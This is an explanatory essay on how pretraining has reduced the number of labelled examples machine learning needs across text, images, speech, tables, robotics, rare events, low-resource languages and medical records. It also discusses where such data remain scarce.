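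The 40,000 marks where the curves flattened, which is a demanding target. When Yogatama and colleagues first trained BERT on other labelled tasks, including two other sets of reading questions, it scored 62.9 on SQuAD before it had seen a single SQuAD label. To reward this kind of head start, they split the training data into batches and added up how badly each batch surprised a model trained on the earlier ones:

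$$\ell = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=2}^{M}\log_2 p(\text{labels in batch } i \mid \text{batches } 1,\dots,i-1)$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of labels in the first batch and *K* the number of possible answers, so the first term is the cost of pure guessing. A model that learns quickly gives the right labels a high probability early on and gets a low total. BERT's total on SQuAD was 102.4 thousand bits, and it fell to 31.7 thousand after training on the other tasks. Its final F1 score rose only from 86.5 to 87.1. Anyone who looked only at final scores would have thought the extra training almost worthless, although it made a huge difference to a builder with few labels. (Part of the drop arose because the model no longer had to guess its way through the first batch.)

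SQuAD and MNLI use public text. *An Evaluation of Transfer Learning for Classifying Sales Engagement Emails*, by Liu, Dmitriev and colleagues at Outreach (2019), covers a more typical business problem. Outreach's software sends sales emails for other companies, and the team wanted to sort the replies into "positive", "objection", "unsubscribe" and "not sure". The emails were too sensitive to send to outside contractors, so the company labelled 3,840 of them itself. Its clients also wanted to add their own categories, using at most a few hundred examples for each.

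With 50 labels, the best method left the pretrained models unchanged and trained a small classifier on their features. It sorted 67% of the test emails correctly, a modest gain over the 56% from always answering "objection". Fine-tuned BERT did worse at first, but it overtook the simpler methods at about 300 labels and reached 82% with 500 and 87% with 3,000. The simpler methods needed about 2,000 labels to reach 80%. Fine-tuning therefore saved a lot of labelling, but only for a team that already had a few hundred labels.

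Fine-tuning usually adds a final layer in which the categories are just numbers, so the model has to infer what they mean. Another method is to fine-tune the model to complete a sentence. After a passage, for example, the input might continue "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", and the model fills in "yes" or "no". Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many labels this wording saves. They trained RoBERTa-Large 1,892 times, on samples that started at 10 examples, and averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves over the range of accuracy that both of them covered:

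$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{a_2-a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2}\big[n_{\text{plain}}(a)-n_{\text{prompt}}(a)\big]\,da$$

where *n*(*a*) is the number of labels that a method needs to reach accuracy *a*. The wording was worth about 3,500 labels on MNLI, 750 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 280 on a smaller task similar to MNLI. On a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did harm, equivalent to losing about 420 labels.

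Le Scao and Rush also replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the answers meant nothing until the model had learned them. On MNLI, this reduced the 3,500 labels saved by only about 150, less than the margin of error. On a task with just 250 examples, it reduced the 90 labels saved by 78. A model can evidently learn what an arbitrary answer stands for if it has plenty of examples, but with few it gets most of the benefit from answers it already understands. This is presumably one reason clear category names matter so much when a builder has no labels.

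Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, trained 7,680 models on 12 tasks, varying both the number of labels (32, 128, 512 or 2,048) and the size of the model (77 million to 3 billion weights). On BoolQ, a model with 800 million weights scored 65.0% with 32 labels and 77.0% with 128. GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger, had scored 77.5% with a few dozen examples in its prompt. The 96 extra labels therefore helped about as much as having 200 times more weights. People labelling SQuAD took about a minute per question, so at that rate 96 labels would take less than two hours.

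Extra labels made little difference when the model had to answer open questions from memory. The same 800-million-weight model scored 12.0% on trivia questions with 32 labels and 10.7% with 2,048, while GPT-3 scored 71.2%. To check whether the datasets caused this result, Kirstain and colleagues posed the same factual questions in different formats to their largest model. When it had to answer from memory, going from 32 labels to 2,048 raised its F1 score from 14.7 to 17.5. With a list of candidate answers, the score rose from 64.2 to 75.4, and with a passage that contained the answer, it rose from 77.1 to 82.0.

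Their explanation is that labels teach a strategy, such as eliminating unlikely candidates, that carries over from one question to the next. Facts don't carry over in this way, so learning that Palikir is the capital of Micronesia doesn't help anyone name the capital of Nauru. The model did far better with the passage and 32 labels than with 2,048 labels and no passage. The results suggest that if a model gets a company's facts wrong, adding the relevant document to its input will help a builder more than adding labels.

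### Images and speech

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, ran a similar experiment on ImageNet's thousand categories. They pretrained a large network on the photographs without labels, by training it to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on 1% of the labels, at most 13 per category, and used it to train a network of standard size. That network classified 73.9% of new photographs correctly, compared with 25.4% for one trained from scratch on the same labels. With 10% of the labels, it reached 77.5%, slightly better than ordinary training with all the labels.

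Thirteen labels per category still comes to about 13,000, and the network had also learned from more than a million unlabelled photographs of the same kind. A factory with 100 scratched phones does not have that much data. Models that learn from captioned pictures reduce this problem. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) pretrained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Given only the names of ImageNet's categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of a well-known earlier network trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet labels.

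Current vision-language models extend the same approach. But CLIP did poorly on satellite images and on tumours in tissue samples, much as one would expect from Warden's 2017 rule of thumb. Across the 2021 paper's datasets, giving CLIP a category's name was as useful as giving it anywhere from less than one labelled picture of that category to 184, with a median of about five.

For speech, a label is a transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, pretrained a network on 53,200 hours of English audiobooks without transcripts. They hid about half of each recording and trained the network to pick out the missing sound from among 100 wrong alternatives. They then fine-tuned it on different amounts of transcribed speech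 and tested it on a "clean" set of recordings and a harder "other" set.

| Transcribed speech | Error rate, clean | Error rate, other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 hours | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 960 hours, no pretraining | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The ten minutes of transcribed speech consisted of 48 recordings. The pretrained network did slightly better with 100 hours of transcribed speech than a network without pretraining did with 960, so pretraining reduced the transcripts needed by about nine-tenths even at very low error rates. The ten-minute result also depended on plenty of untranscribed recordings and text, both of which are abundant in English. When the researchers pretrained on 960 hours of audio instead of 53,200, the error rates rose to 6.8% and 10.8%. They also used a separate language model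 to choose likely sequences of words. For a smaller version of the network, using a simpler language model raised the error rate on clean speech from 6.9% to 9.1%.

Later systems improved on these numbers. *data2vec* (2022) used the same ten minutes, the same unlabelled audio and the simpler language model, and reduced the smaller network's error rates from 9.1% to 7.9% and from 15.6% to 12.3%. *SPEAR* (2025) tested newer models with 10 and 100 hours of transcripts. Those pretrained only on speech did slightly better than those pretrained on speech and other sounds, especially when transcripts were scarce. Few-shot prompting is now used for speech too. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) includes a model that can transcribe a language absent from its training when given a few transcribed examples as input, though less-resourced languages present additional difficulties.

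### When labels start to pay

Once a large model could do many tasks from a description, builders could start with no labels. They then had a new reason to study learning curves, to find how many labels they would need before training their own small model became worthwhile. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, looked for this number on eight public tasks. They fine-tuned the small models BERT and RoBERTa on growing samples, 100 times at each size, and compared them with prompted models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.

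The table gives the number of labels at which the best fine-tuned small model overtook the best prompted model on average. The numbers in brackets allow for variation between runs by requiring the small model's average minus one standard deviation to exceed the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation.

| Task | Categories | Prompt with description only | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
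| Types of question | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
| News topics | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
| Grammatical sentences | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| Film reviews | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |

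The paper's title gives the break-even point as 100 labels, but this is an average, and hardly any of these tasks come close to it. Sorting texts by topic took fewer when the prompt had no examples, and BoolQ took more than 40 times as many. Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the number of categories, since the tasks with two categories needed the most labels. That may not be the cause, because their two-category tasks mostly require judging meaning or grammar, while a small model can recognise a topic from its vocabulary. A better prompted model also raises the break-even point, even if the small model learns as fast as before, so these numbers are probably too low for the prompted models of 2026.

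In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on 30 specialised tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 labels. Accuracy rose sharply with the first 50 labels on some tasks, and reached human level with a few dozen on some. On others it barely changed until the model had many more labels, then jumped. On most tasks it had levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 labels. A builder who labelled 5,000 examples per task to reach 90% of human-level performance would have labelled about 2,600 more than necessary on average, which implies an average need of around 2,400. The same calculation gives about 1,100 for 70%.

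A task's score without labels turned out to be a poor guide to how many it would need. Je and Raffel found a better one in the gradients, the directions in which each training example would push the model's weights. They took 32 labelled examples on which the model was unsure and measured how far their gradients agreed. From this they predicted a number *A* between 0 and 1, the area under the task's learning curve, and hence the curve itself:

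$$f(x) = x^{(1-A)/A}$$

Here *f* is the share of the possible improvement, and *x* runs from 0 to 1 as the number of labels rises to 5,000 on a logarithmic scale. The formula predicts that reaching 90% of the improvement takes about 270 labels if *A* is 0.8 and about 2,800 if *A* is 0.4. The predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average, so the method gives only a rough budget. The method worked badly for two broad sets of exam questions, one of them medical, on which the model remained below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples. These tests rely heavily on factual knowledge, so the result resembles what Kirstain and colleagues found for trivia.

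In most results from 2026, prompted models performed slightly worse than trained ones. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reports that a single example in the prompt helped a great deal and that more than a few added little or nothing, but the prompted models usually still fell slightly short of conventionally trained classifiers. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart sorted survey responses into 16 categories. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached an F1 score of 96%, against 83% for GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt. It also processed 10,000 responses in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence about current models. A combination of the two scored 97.5% for 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 alone, which suggests that a builder can reserve the large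 model for the few cases where it helps.

Šuppa and Kopčan tested typed decision models, which are more recent. With only a written question, Jev matched the published method on five of the six test sets with two categories and on none of the five with more than 300. The researchers then compared methods that each used 500 training labels on 13 cases where Jev had fallen short. Fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa closed a median 59% of the gap. Using the same labels to improve Jev's questions and adjust its answers closed 72%, with a median cost of $1.66 and a median search time of 11 minutes. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 27 billion weights nearly closed the gap and took about an hour on a specialised chip. These results overstate how much a typical task gains from labels, because the researchers chose cases where the written question alone had failed.

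These results also give less reason to think that a builder can replace the labels by writing down the annotators' unstated rules. Adding sentences that stated those rules raised the score by 2.5 points, while the full set of improved questions raised it by 14.4. Most of the gain came from asking several questions, sometimes with similar labelled examples attached, and using labels to learn how to combine the answers. Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether a plain question would be enough, so a builder has to try one and measure the result.

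### Reasons to distrust the smallest numbers

Results from a few examples vary a lot from run to run. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, reviewed 415 papers on this problem and found that 254 of them acknowledged it without investigating further. In some experiments, reordering the examples in a prompt took a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. This variation also explains the "never" entries in the break-even table. For requests to a voice assistant, fine-tuning overtook prompting with examples at 50 labels on average, but it was not reliably ahead even with all 15,000. Although a published average over 20 or 100 runs summarizes a method fairly, a company will probably label one set of 50 examples and train once, so the average is a poor forecast of its result.

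A more serious objection is that researchers use some labels without counting them. They often choose a prompt's wording, the number of training steps and many other settings by checking which ones score best on a large set of labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured what happens without those extra labels. They gave nine language models five examples of each kind of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about a dozen possible prompt wordings for each kind. They chose a wording using only the five examples, for instance by hiding each one in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four.

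The wordings they chose this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, and improved on an average wording by only 20% to 40% as much as the best did. With the largest version of GPT-3, they picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models could learn from a few examples. They argue that if a researcher has a thousand labels for choosing a prompt, the result should be compared with a method that trains on those labels.

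The objection applies to several of the most striking results. Baevski and colleagues chose the settings for their ten-minute speech recogniser using a development set with about five hours of transcribed speech, 30 times as much as they trained it on. Howard and Ruder tuned their settings on labelled film reviews, which makes their 100-label result for film reviews suspect, though they used mostly the same settings for the news stories. Šuppa and Kopčan report that they used 376 to 1,000 validation labels in addition to their 500 training labels, for a total of 876 to 1,500. Kirstain and colleagues took a quarter of each small sample for validation, so their total of 128 labels includes the validation labels. The result for complaint tweets is also fairly safe, because Alex and colleagues released only 50 of the tweets with labels.

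Wording still matters with newer models. In the 2026 experiments, rewriting the question raised Jev's score at sorting hateful posts from 41.9 to 53.2, but the researchers needed labels to find out which rewrite was best. The method recommended in the biomedical study also needs labels, because the examples for each prompt are chosen from a pool of labelled articles by their similarity to the article in question. The study does not show how well this works when the pool is small.

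Models may also have seen public benchmarks during pretraining, which would make prompting appear to need fewer labels than it does. In the break-even experiment, Llama 3 did about as well as a fine-tuned model on voice-assistant requests but much worse on news and on film reviews. Pecher and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included the voice-assistant set, but they could not check. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test any of their models for this problem. The sales emails and Walmart's survey responses are presumably safer because they came from inside companies, but those experiments used older models, BERT and GPT-3.5. None of the experiments described here measured a full learning curve for a current model on text that had never been public, which would be the closest match to what a company would face.

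A model can also score well in an experiment but perform worse in a product. Liu and colleagues labelled only first replies to sales emails. They warned that a model trained on these would do worse on later replies, which they had noticed contain more positive answers and fewer requests to unsubscribe. Similarly, the speech recognisers were trained and tested on recordings of people reading books aloud, which are much easier to transcribe than the speech of an angry customer on a mobile phone.

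Rare categories require more labelling, even when the curve looks favourable. Howard and Ruder drew equal numbers of each category for their 100 labels, but a company usually starts with whatever examples arrive. Only one sales email in 18 was "not sure", so a random 50 would contain about three, and the category remained hard to separate from the others even with the full training set. Fine-tuned BERT's final score was 87%, so it misclassified about one email in eight. That would probably be acceptable for comparing email templates, one of Outreach's purposes, because many of the errors average out. It would probably not be acceptable for deciding automatically whom to stop emailing.

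## Data that remain hard to obtain

Pretraining has reduced the need for labels most for text, photographs and recorded English, which are abundant on the web. It helps less where the web has little relevant data, or where data from one place are of little use in another. The hardest cases are company tables, robot movements, rare events, languages with few recordings, confidential records and expert judgement.

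### Tables

Ng says in his letter that most machine learning applications use structured data, and he doubts that pretraining can help much with it. A film review and a complaint are both in English, but Ng says a list of the Titanic's survivors "probably has little in common with your company's supply chain data". The number 3 might be a passenger's class in one table and a count of late deliveries in another.

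Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) start from the same observation in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They avoided the problem by pretraining their model, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds in random noise, and applies random formulas and decision rules as the values move through the network. Some points in the network become columns, and one becomes the answer to predict. TabPFN receives each table with some answers hidden and learns to fill them in.

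A company can give TabPFN its own table, with labelled and unlabelled rows together, and get predictions without changing the model's weights. This is few-shot prompting with rows instead of sentences. TabPFN has no advance information about what a 3 means in a new table, but it was trained to infer this from the other rows and to handle missing values and irrelevant columns.

The standard tool for tables over the previous twenty years was gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with several such methods on 57 public datasets of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification tasks, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed methods that had been tuned for four hours. It scored 0.939, while CatBoost, the best of the other methods at default settings, scored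 0.752. The scale sets the worst method on each dataset to 0 and the best to 1, which makes small differences look large.

TabPFN matched the default version of CatBoost with half the training rows, which is the more useful result for someone deciding how much data to collect. Pretraining therefore cut the data needed by a factor of about two, whereas on text it often cut it by a factor of ten or more. Tables seem to have less in common with each other than texts do, as Ng argued, but more than he allowed.

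Later versions mainly raised the size limit. *TabPFN-2.5* appeared in November 2025, *TabPFN-3* in May 2026 and *TabPFN-3.5* in September 2026, all from Prior Labs, the company that develops the model. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists these recommended maximums:

| Version | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,000 | 100 |
| Version 2 (the 2025 paper) | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
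| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The row and column limits are soft, and builders could not always reach both at once. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) gives a limit of 50,000 rows for version 2.5, and for version 3 it describes a trade-off in which a table with a million rows can have only 200 columns.

TabPFN-3.5 also ranks first on TabArena, a standard collection of 51 datasets. It leads AutoGluon, which automatically tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points, which means it wins about two in three comparisons between them.

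Most such comparisons test a model on randomly chosen rows from the same table as its training data, which is often easier than the real job. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of fraud. An investigator searching last year's transactions can test a model on a random sample of them, but a bank trying to stop fraud as it happens needs a model that works on transactions later than any in its training data. A model trained on records from some hospitals may also have to work in a new one. On 142 datasets, pretrained table models did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but older methods did better on larger tables and on new groups, such as an unseen hospital. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes a pretrained table model, so they had no obvious reason to make such models look bad.

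TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on that benchmark. Tuned conventional neural networks still do better on new groups, later dates and large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later dates when tables have at most 100,000 rows. Prior Labs ran this test itself and used a slightly different procedure for grouped data.

An independent test, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve medical predictions. TabPFN beat the best older method on two and lost on ten. Most of the gaps were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and TabPFN typically took more than five times as long to run. The comparison slightly favoured the older methods, because choosing the best of twelve after seeing their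 scores rewards luck. The smallest dataset had 788 patients, so the results are weak evidence about a clinic with 50. *Beyond IID* also leaves out datasets with fewer than 100 training rows. The evidence for tables is therefore much better for hundreds or thousands of labels than for dozens.

Companies usually own the tables they want to learn from, and the labels are often free because the company eventually sees whether a customer leaves or stays. But those labels arrive late. One of the twelve medical tasks was to predict whether a patient would survive five years, and confirming survival takes five years regardless of budget. A small company also has to check the model's licence. Anyone may download TabPFN-3.5 for research and trials, but using it in a product requires a commercial agreement.

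### Robot movements

Language models can learn from the vast amount of text that people have written for their own reasons. Robots need recordings that pair camera images with a robot's movements, and until recently almost nobody had a reason to make them. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual method, teleoperation. A person steers a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer records the images and movements, and a model then learns to predict the next movement from the images. Every hour of data takes up a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the robot is touching. Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

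*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. That figure is plausible, since a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, and its owners had collected it in under a year. At that rate, robots would need another 100,000 years to catch up.

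Goldberg considers two shortcuts, simulation and online video, and finds both inadequate. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but badly for robots that handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from it. He recommends using conventional engineering to help put robots to work on narrow jobs, where they can collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. He has a stake in this solution, and the data cover a narrow range of movements, but they show how quickly the rate of collection can change.

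The gap has narrowed a lot since. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, and the company had more than 500,000 hours for its next model, GEN-1. That is about 57 years of data, which reduces Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to 1 to roughly 1,750 to 1. When the company announced GEN-0, it said robotics was "no longer limited by data". That seems premature, although a year of handling objects may well teach a robot more than a year of reading teaches a language model. The company could collect so much partly because none of GEN-1's pretraining data came from robots. Its later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from people who do it with a pair of handheld grippers.

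Outsiders have less robot data to work with. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) lists the main open collections, including Open X-Embodiment, with over a million recordings from 22 types of robot, and DROID, with 76,000 recordings from 564 scenes.

Pretraining on such data has started to reduce the number of demonstrations that a robot needs for a new task. A conventional number is about 100, which *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, supplies for each of 18 tasks. Each demonstration lasts about 36 seconds, for a total of an hour of recording per task. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts across ten tasks after seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. Brief fine-tuning on about 50 demonstrations, or five minutes of data, raised this to 83%. The company chose the tasks,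 which were short and simple, such as unzipping a pouch, and a robot that fails one time in six is still far from being a product. But the pattern resembles GPT-3's early results with few-shot prompting.

Practice can replace some of the demonstrations. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained robot model a single demonstration of each new task. The model then moved in roughly the right way but sometimes succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. The researchers froze it and trained a small add-on to correct its movements by trial and error, replaying the rare successes more often so that failures would not dominate the training. A real two-armed robot improved after about six hours of this training. The method saves the demonstrator's time, but it occupies a robot for hours and needs some way to tell whether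 each attempt succeeded.

In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026), researchers at Apple let general AI models control a robot arm directly, without any demonstrations. The model examines camera images, writes code to move the arm, checks the result and tries again. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the arm succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials, against 49 and 30 for two leading models trained on robot data. Without being shown how, the system pushed a flat book to the edge of a table to grip it. The comparison favoured Apple's system somewhat, because it could recover from errors that ended the other models' trials, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

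Bagherieh and colleagues call their approach "not yet practical" because it is slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which the robot spent waiting for the model's output, while the better of the two specialised models averaged 44 seconds when it succeeded. Even so, a general model may already be able to do many simple jobs slowly, in which case robot data would matter mostly for speed and for delicate movements that are hard to reason out. Success rates have also risen quickly. On a simulated benchmark, the same system succeeded 35% of the time with the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% with Opus 5.5.

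Companies are buying recordings of human work in bulk. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to robots"; Yi, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory where sewing workers get an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear head-mounted cameras. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of such video in two years from up to 600,000 people. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that workers there film household chores for pay. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that some Indian factories also ask workers to wear cameras.

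JD's 10 million hours of video would come to about 1,140 years. That much robot data would substantially narrow Goldberg's gap, but video is less useful because a camera does not record force or touch, and a human hand differs from a gripper. Video still seems to help. According to Yi, Nvidia used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video for its GR00T 2 model, and average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

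### Rare events

Some data are scarce because the events they record rarely happen. Driving is the usual example. Oscar Beijbom, who co-founded the machine-learning company Nyckel, told Kaul in the interview *Oscar Beijbom, co-founder and CTO of Nyckel* that a car's cameras may perform poorly when people wear shiny rain gear, when it rains, at dusk, or when the sun shines straight into the lens. He said there might be a hundred such conditions, and that they can occur together.

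The numbers grow quickly. A hundred conditions form

$$\binom{100}{2} = 4{,}950 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700 \text{ triples}$$

and if any number of them can occur at once, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Suppose each condition turns up on one trip in a hundred, independently of the others. A particular pair then turns up on one trip in 10,000, and a particular triple on one in a million. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day would meet that triple about once every 50 days. Real conditions are not independent (rain gear and rain tend to arrive together), so some combinations are much commoner than this and others much rarer.

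A company whose model generalises well may not need examples of every combination. If a model that can handle rain and dusk separately can also handle them together, the company has about a hundred things to teach it instead of 161,700. Beijbom expected better pretraining to help in this way. The difficult combinations are those whose conditions interact, such as low sun reflecting off a wet coat, and it is hard to know in advance which ones they are.

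Pretraining does not shorten the tests. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure. The imaginary fleet would need 150 days to collect 300 encounters with one particular pair of conditions, and 41 years for one particular triple. A company can stage or simulate some encounters, but it then has to show that they resemble real ones. Simulation is probably more useful for driving than for handling objects, because driving mostly involves avoiding contact.

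The best collections of rare driving events therefore belong to companies with many cars on the road. Goldberg notes that Waymo's robot taxis call a remote human operator when they meet something unfamiliar, which presumably also helps the company find the cases worth keeping. Most builders face a much milder version of the problem. Beijbom thought driving was at least ten times more open-ended than reading scanned invoices, even crumpled ones with oil stains. Ng's smartphone factory is somewhere in between. It could scratch phones on purpose, but those scratches might not look like the ones its machines make.

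### Languages with few recordings

The English speech recogniser that needed only ten minutes of transcripts also relied on plenty of untranscribed speech and written text. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have neither.

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* is the largest attempt to fill the gap. Meta pretrained a speech model on 3.84 million hours of audio in 1,239 languages, plus 460,000 hours in unidentified languages. The finished system covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before. Few-shot prompting extends it to other languages, though Meta acknowledges that this is less accurate than a fully trained system.

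To collect more transcripts, Meta paid local organisations to recruit speakers of several hundred languages. The plan called for only ten people per language, each talking for an hour in answer to questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. The organisations could not always find ten speakers in time. Some fluent speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so other people had to transcribe the recordings, sometimes on paper for a typist to copy later. Spelling varied because many of these languages have no standard spelling. Meta asked different organisations to check samples from 206 languages, and they found 20 in which at least some of the data was labelled as the wrong language.

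A recogniser also needs an established way of writing the language. *Omnilingual ASR* cites a reference database that lacks sufficient information about the scripts of 2,586 languages. Many of these languages may well have a writing system, but a company that wanted to transcribe them would have to find out first.

*From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) reports that 12 carefully prepared hours of transcribed speech gave competitive results for Fongbe, a West African language, with a word error rate of 9.5% on a standard test. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Swahili and five less-resourced languages, found that one pretrained model stopped improving by 150 hours, while a larger one built around a language model was still improving on most of the languages at 300. These findings are compatible, because a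 model can be good enough at 12 hours and still improve a lot with more data. The Fongbe researchers also warn that quality drops much more for low-resource languages than for well-resourced ones when the speech comes from ordinary broadcasts and videos instead of carefully made recordings. Meta's new collection provides an average of ten hours per language, which is therefore enough for a start but probably not for a dependable product.

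More money helps. Kenyan researchers have assembled about 3,000 hours of speech in five of the country's languages, and a wider African project backed by the Gates Foundation aims for tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty. But *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which used the Kenyan recordings, cautions that the transcripts still need checking despite the volume of data. Money also cannot settle who should own the data. Some researchers have avoided this work for fear of taking a community's language data and giving little back. Meta paid the speakers and released its collection openly, so local developers can use the recordings, but so can anyone else.

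### Medical and other confidential records

Hospitals hold millions of records that would be useful for training, but hardly any are on the web. Pretraining therefore helps less with hospital records than with ordinary text. CLIP, for example, performed poorly on tumour images. Many business records, such as Outreach's sales emails, are confidential too.

The law restricts who may see health records and for what purpose. In the United States, a hospital can share records without asking each patient if it first removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, including names and exact dates, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. European Union law treats health data as a special category that organisations may use only under listed conditions, such as explicit consent. Removing every clue to a patient's identity from a doctor's notes is much harder than deleting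 a column of names.

Secrecy also makes it hard to find out which methods work. Shaktah and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier comparisons of TabPFN with older methods on clinical data. Seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured the older methods, and in seven the result depended on the task. Many of the studies relied on private datasets and each prepared its data differently, so nobody can easily tell whether the results differ because of the models or the preparation. Shaktah and colleagues used only public data for this reason, mostly from cancer registries. A hospital with different patients and record-keeping would still have to run its own test.

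Labels are another expense when they require an expert, as X-rays do. Suppose a radiologist takes three minutes over each scan and costs $150 an hour. Fifty labelled scans then cost $375. The 3,000 scans needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% cost $22,500, or $45,000 if two radiologists read each one. Pretraining has made expert labelling affordable for a prototype by reducing the number of training labels, but it lowers the labelling cost of a medical product much less, because most of those labels are used to prove that the product is safe.

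Pretrained models can reduce the number of permissions needed. A hospital that has to train a model from scratch may need to pool its records with other hospitals', and each of them has to agree. A hospital that needs only a few hundred examples can often use its own, and it can run an open-weight model on its own computers so that no record leaves the building. TabPFN didn't require permission for pretraining either, because its pretraining used nobody's records. This helps people who already have lawful access to the data, but it does little for outside developers who don't.

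### Expert judgement

In an interview with Kaul around 2023, Beijbom predicted that the labelling business would stop growing as it had, because products needed fewer labels. A project used to need 10,000 labels "to even get something interesting", he said, and that was why companies such as Scale AI had grown large. With pretrained models, a product manager could label 100 examples personally in about 20 minutes, without writing instructions for strangers or checking their work. Nyckel sells to those product managers, so the forecast suited him, but it was reasonable.

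People who build products with machine learning need less human-labelled data than they once did, but the AI industry still spends heavily on it. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade answers for AI laboratories, reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale about $870 million. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, although part of that price was for hiring Scale's founder. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to write tasks and judge models' answers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That would buy roughly 17,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 2,200 people working full time.

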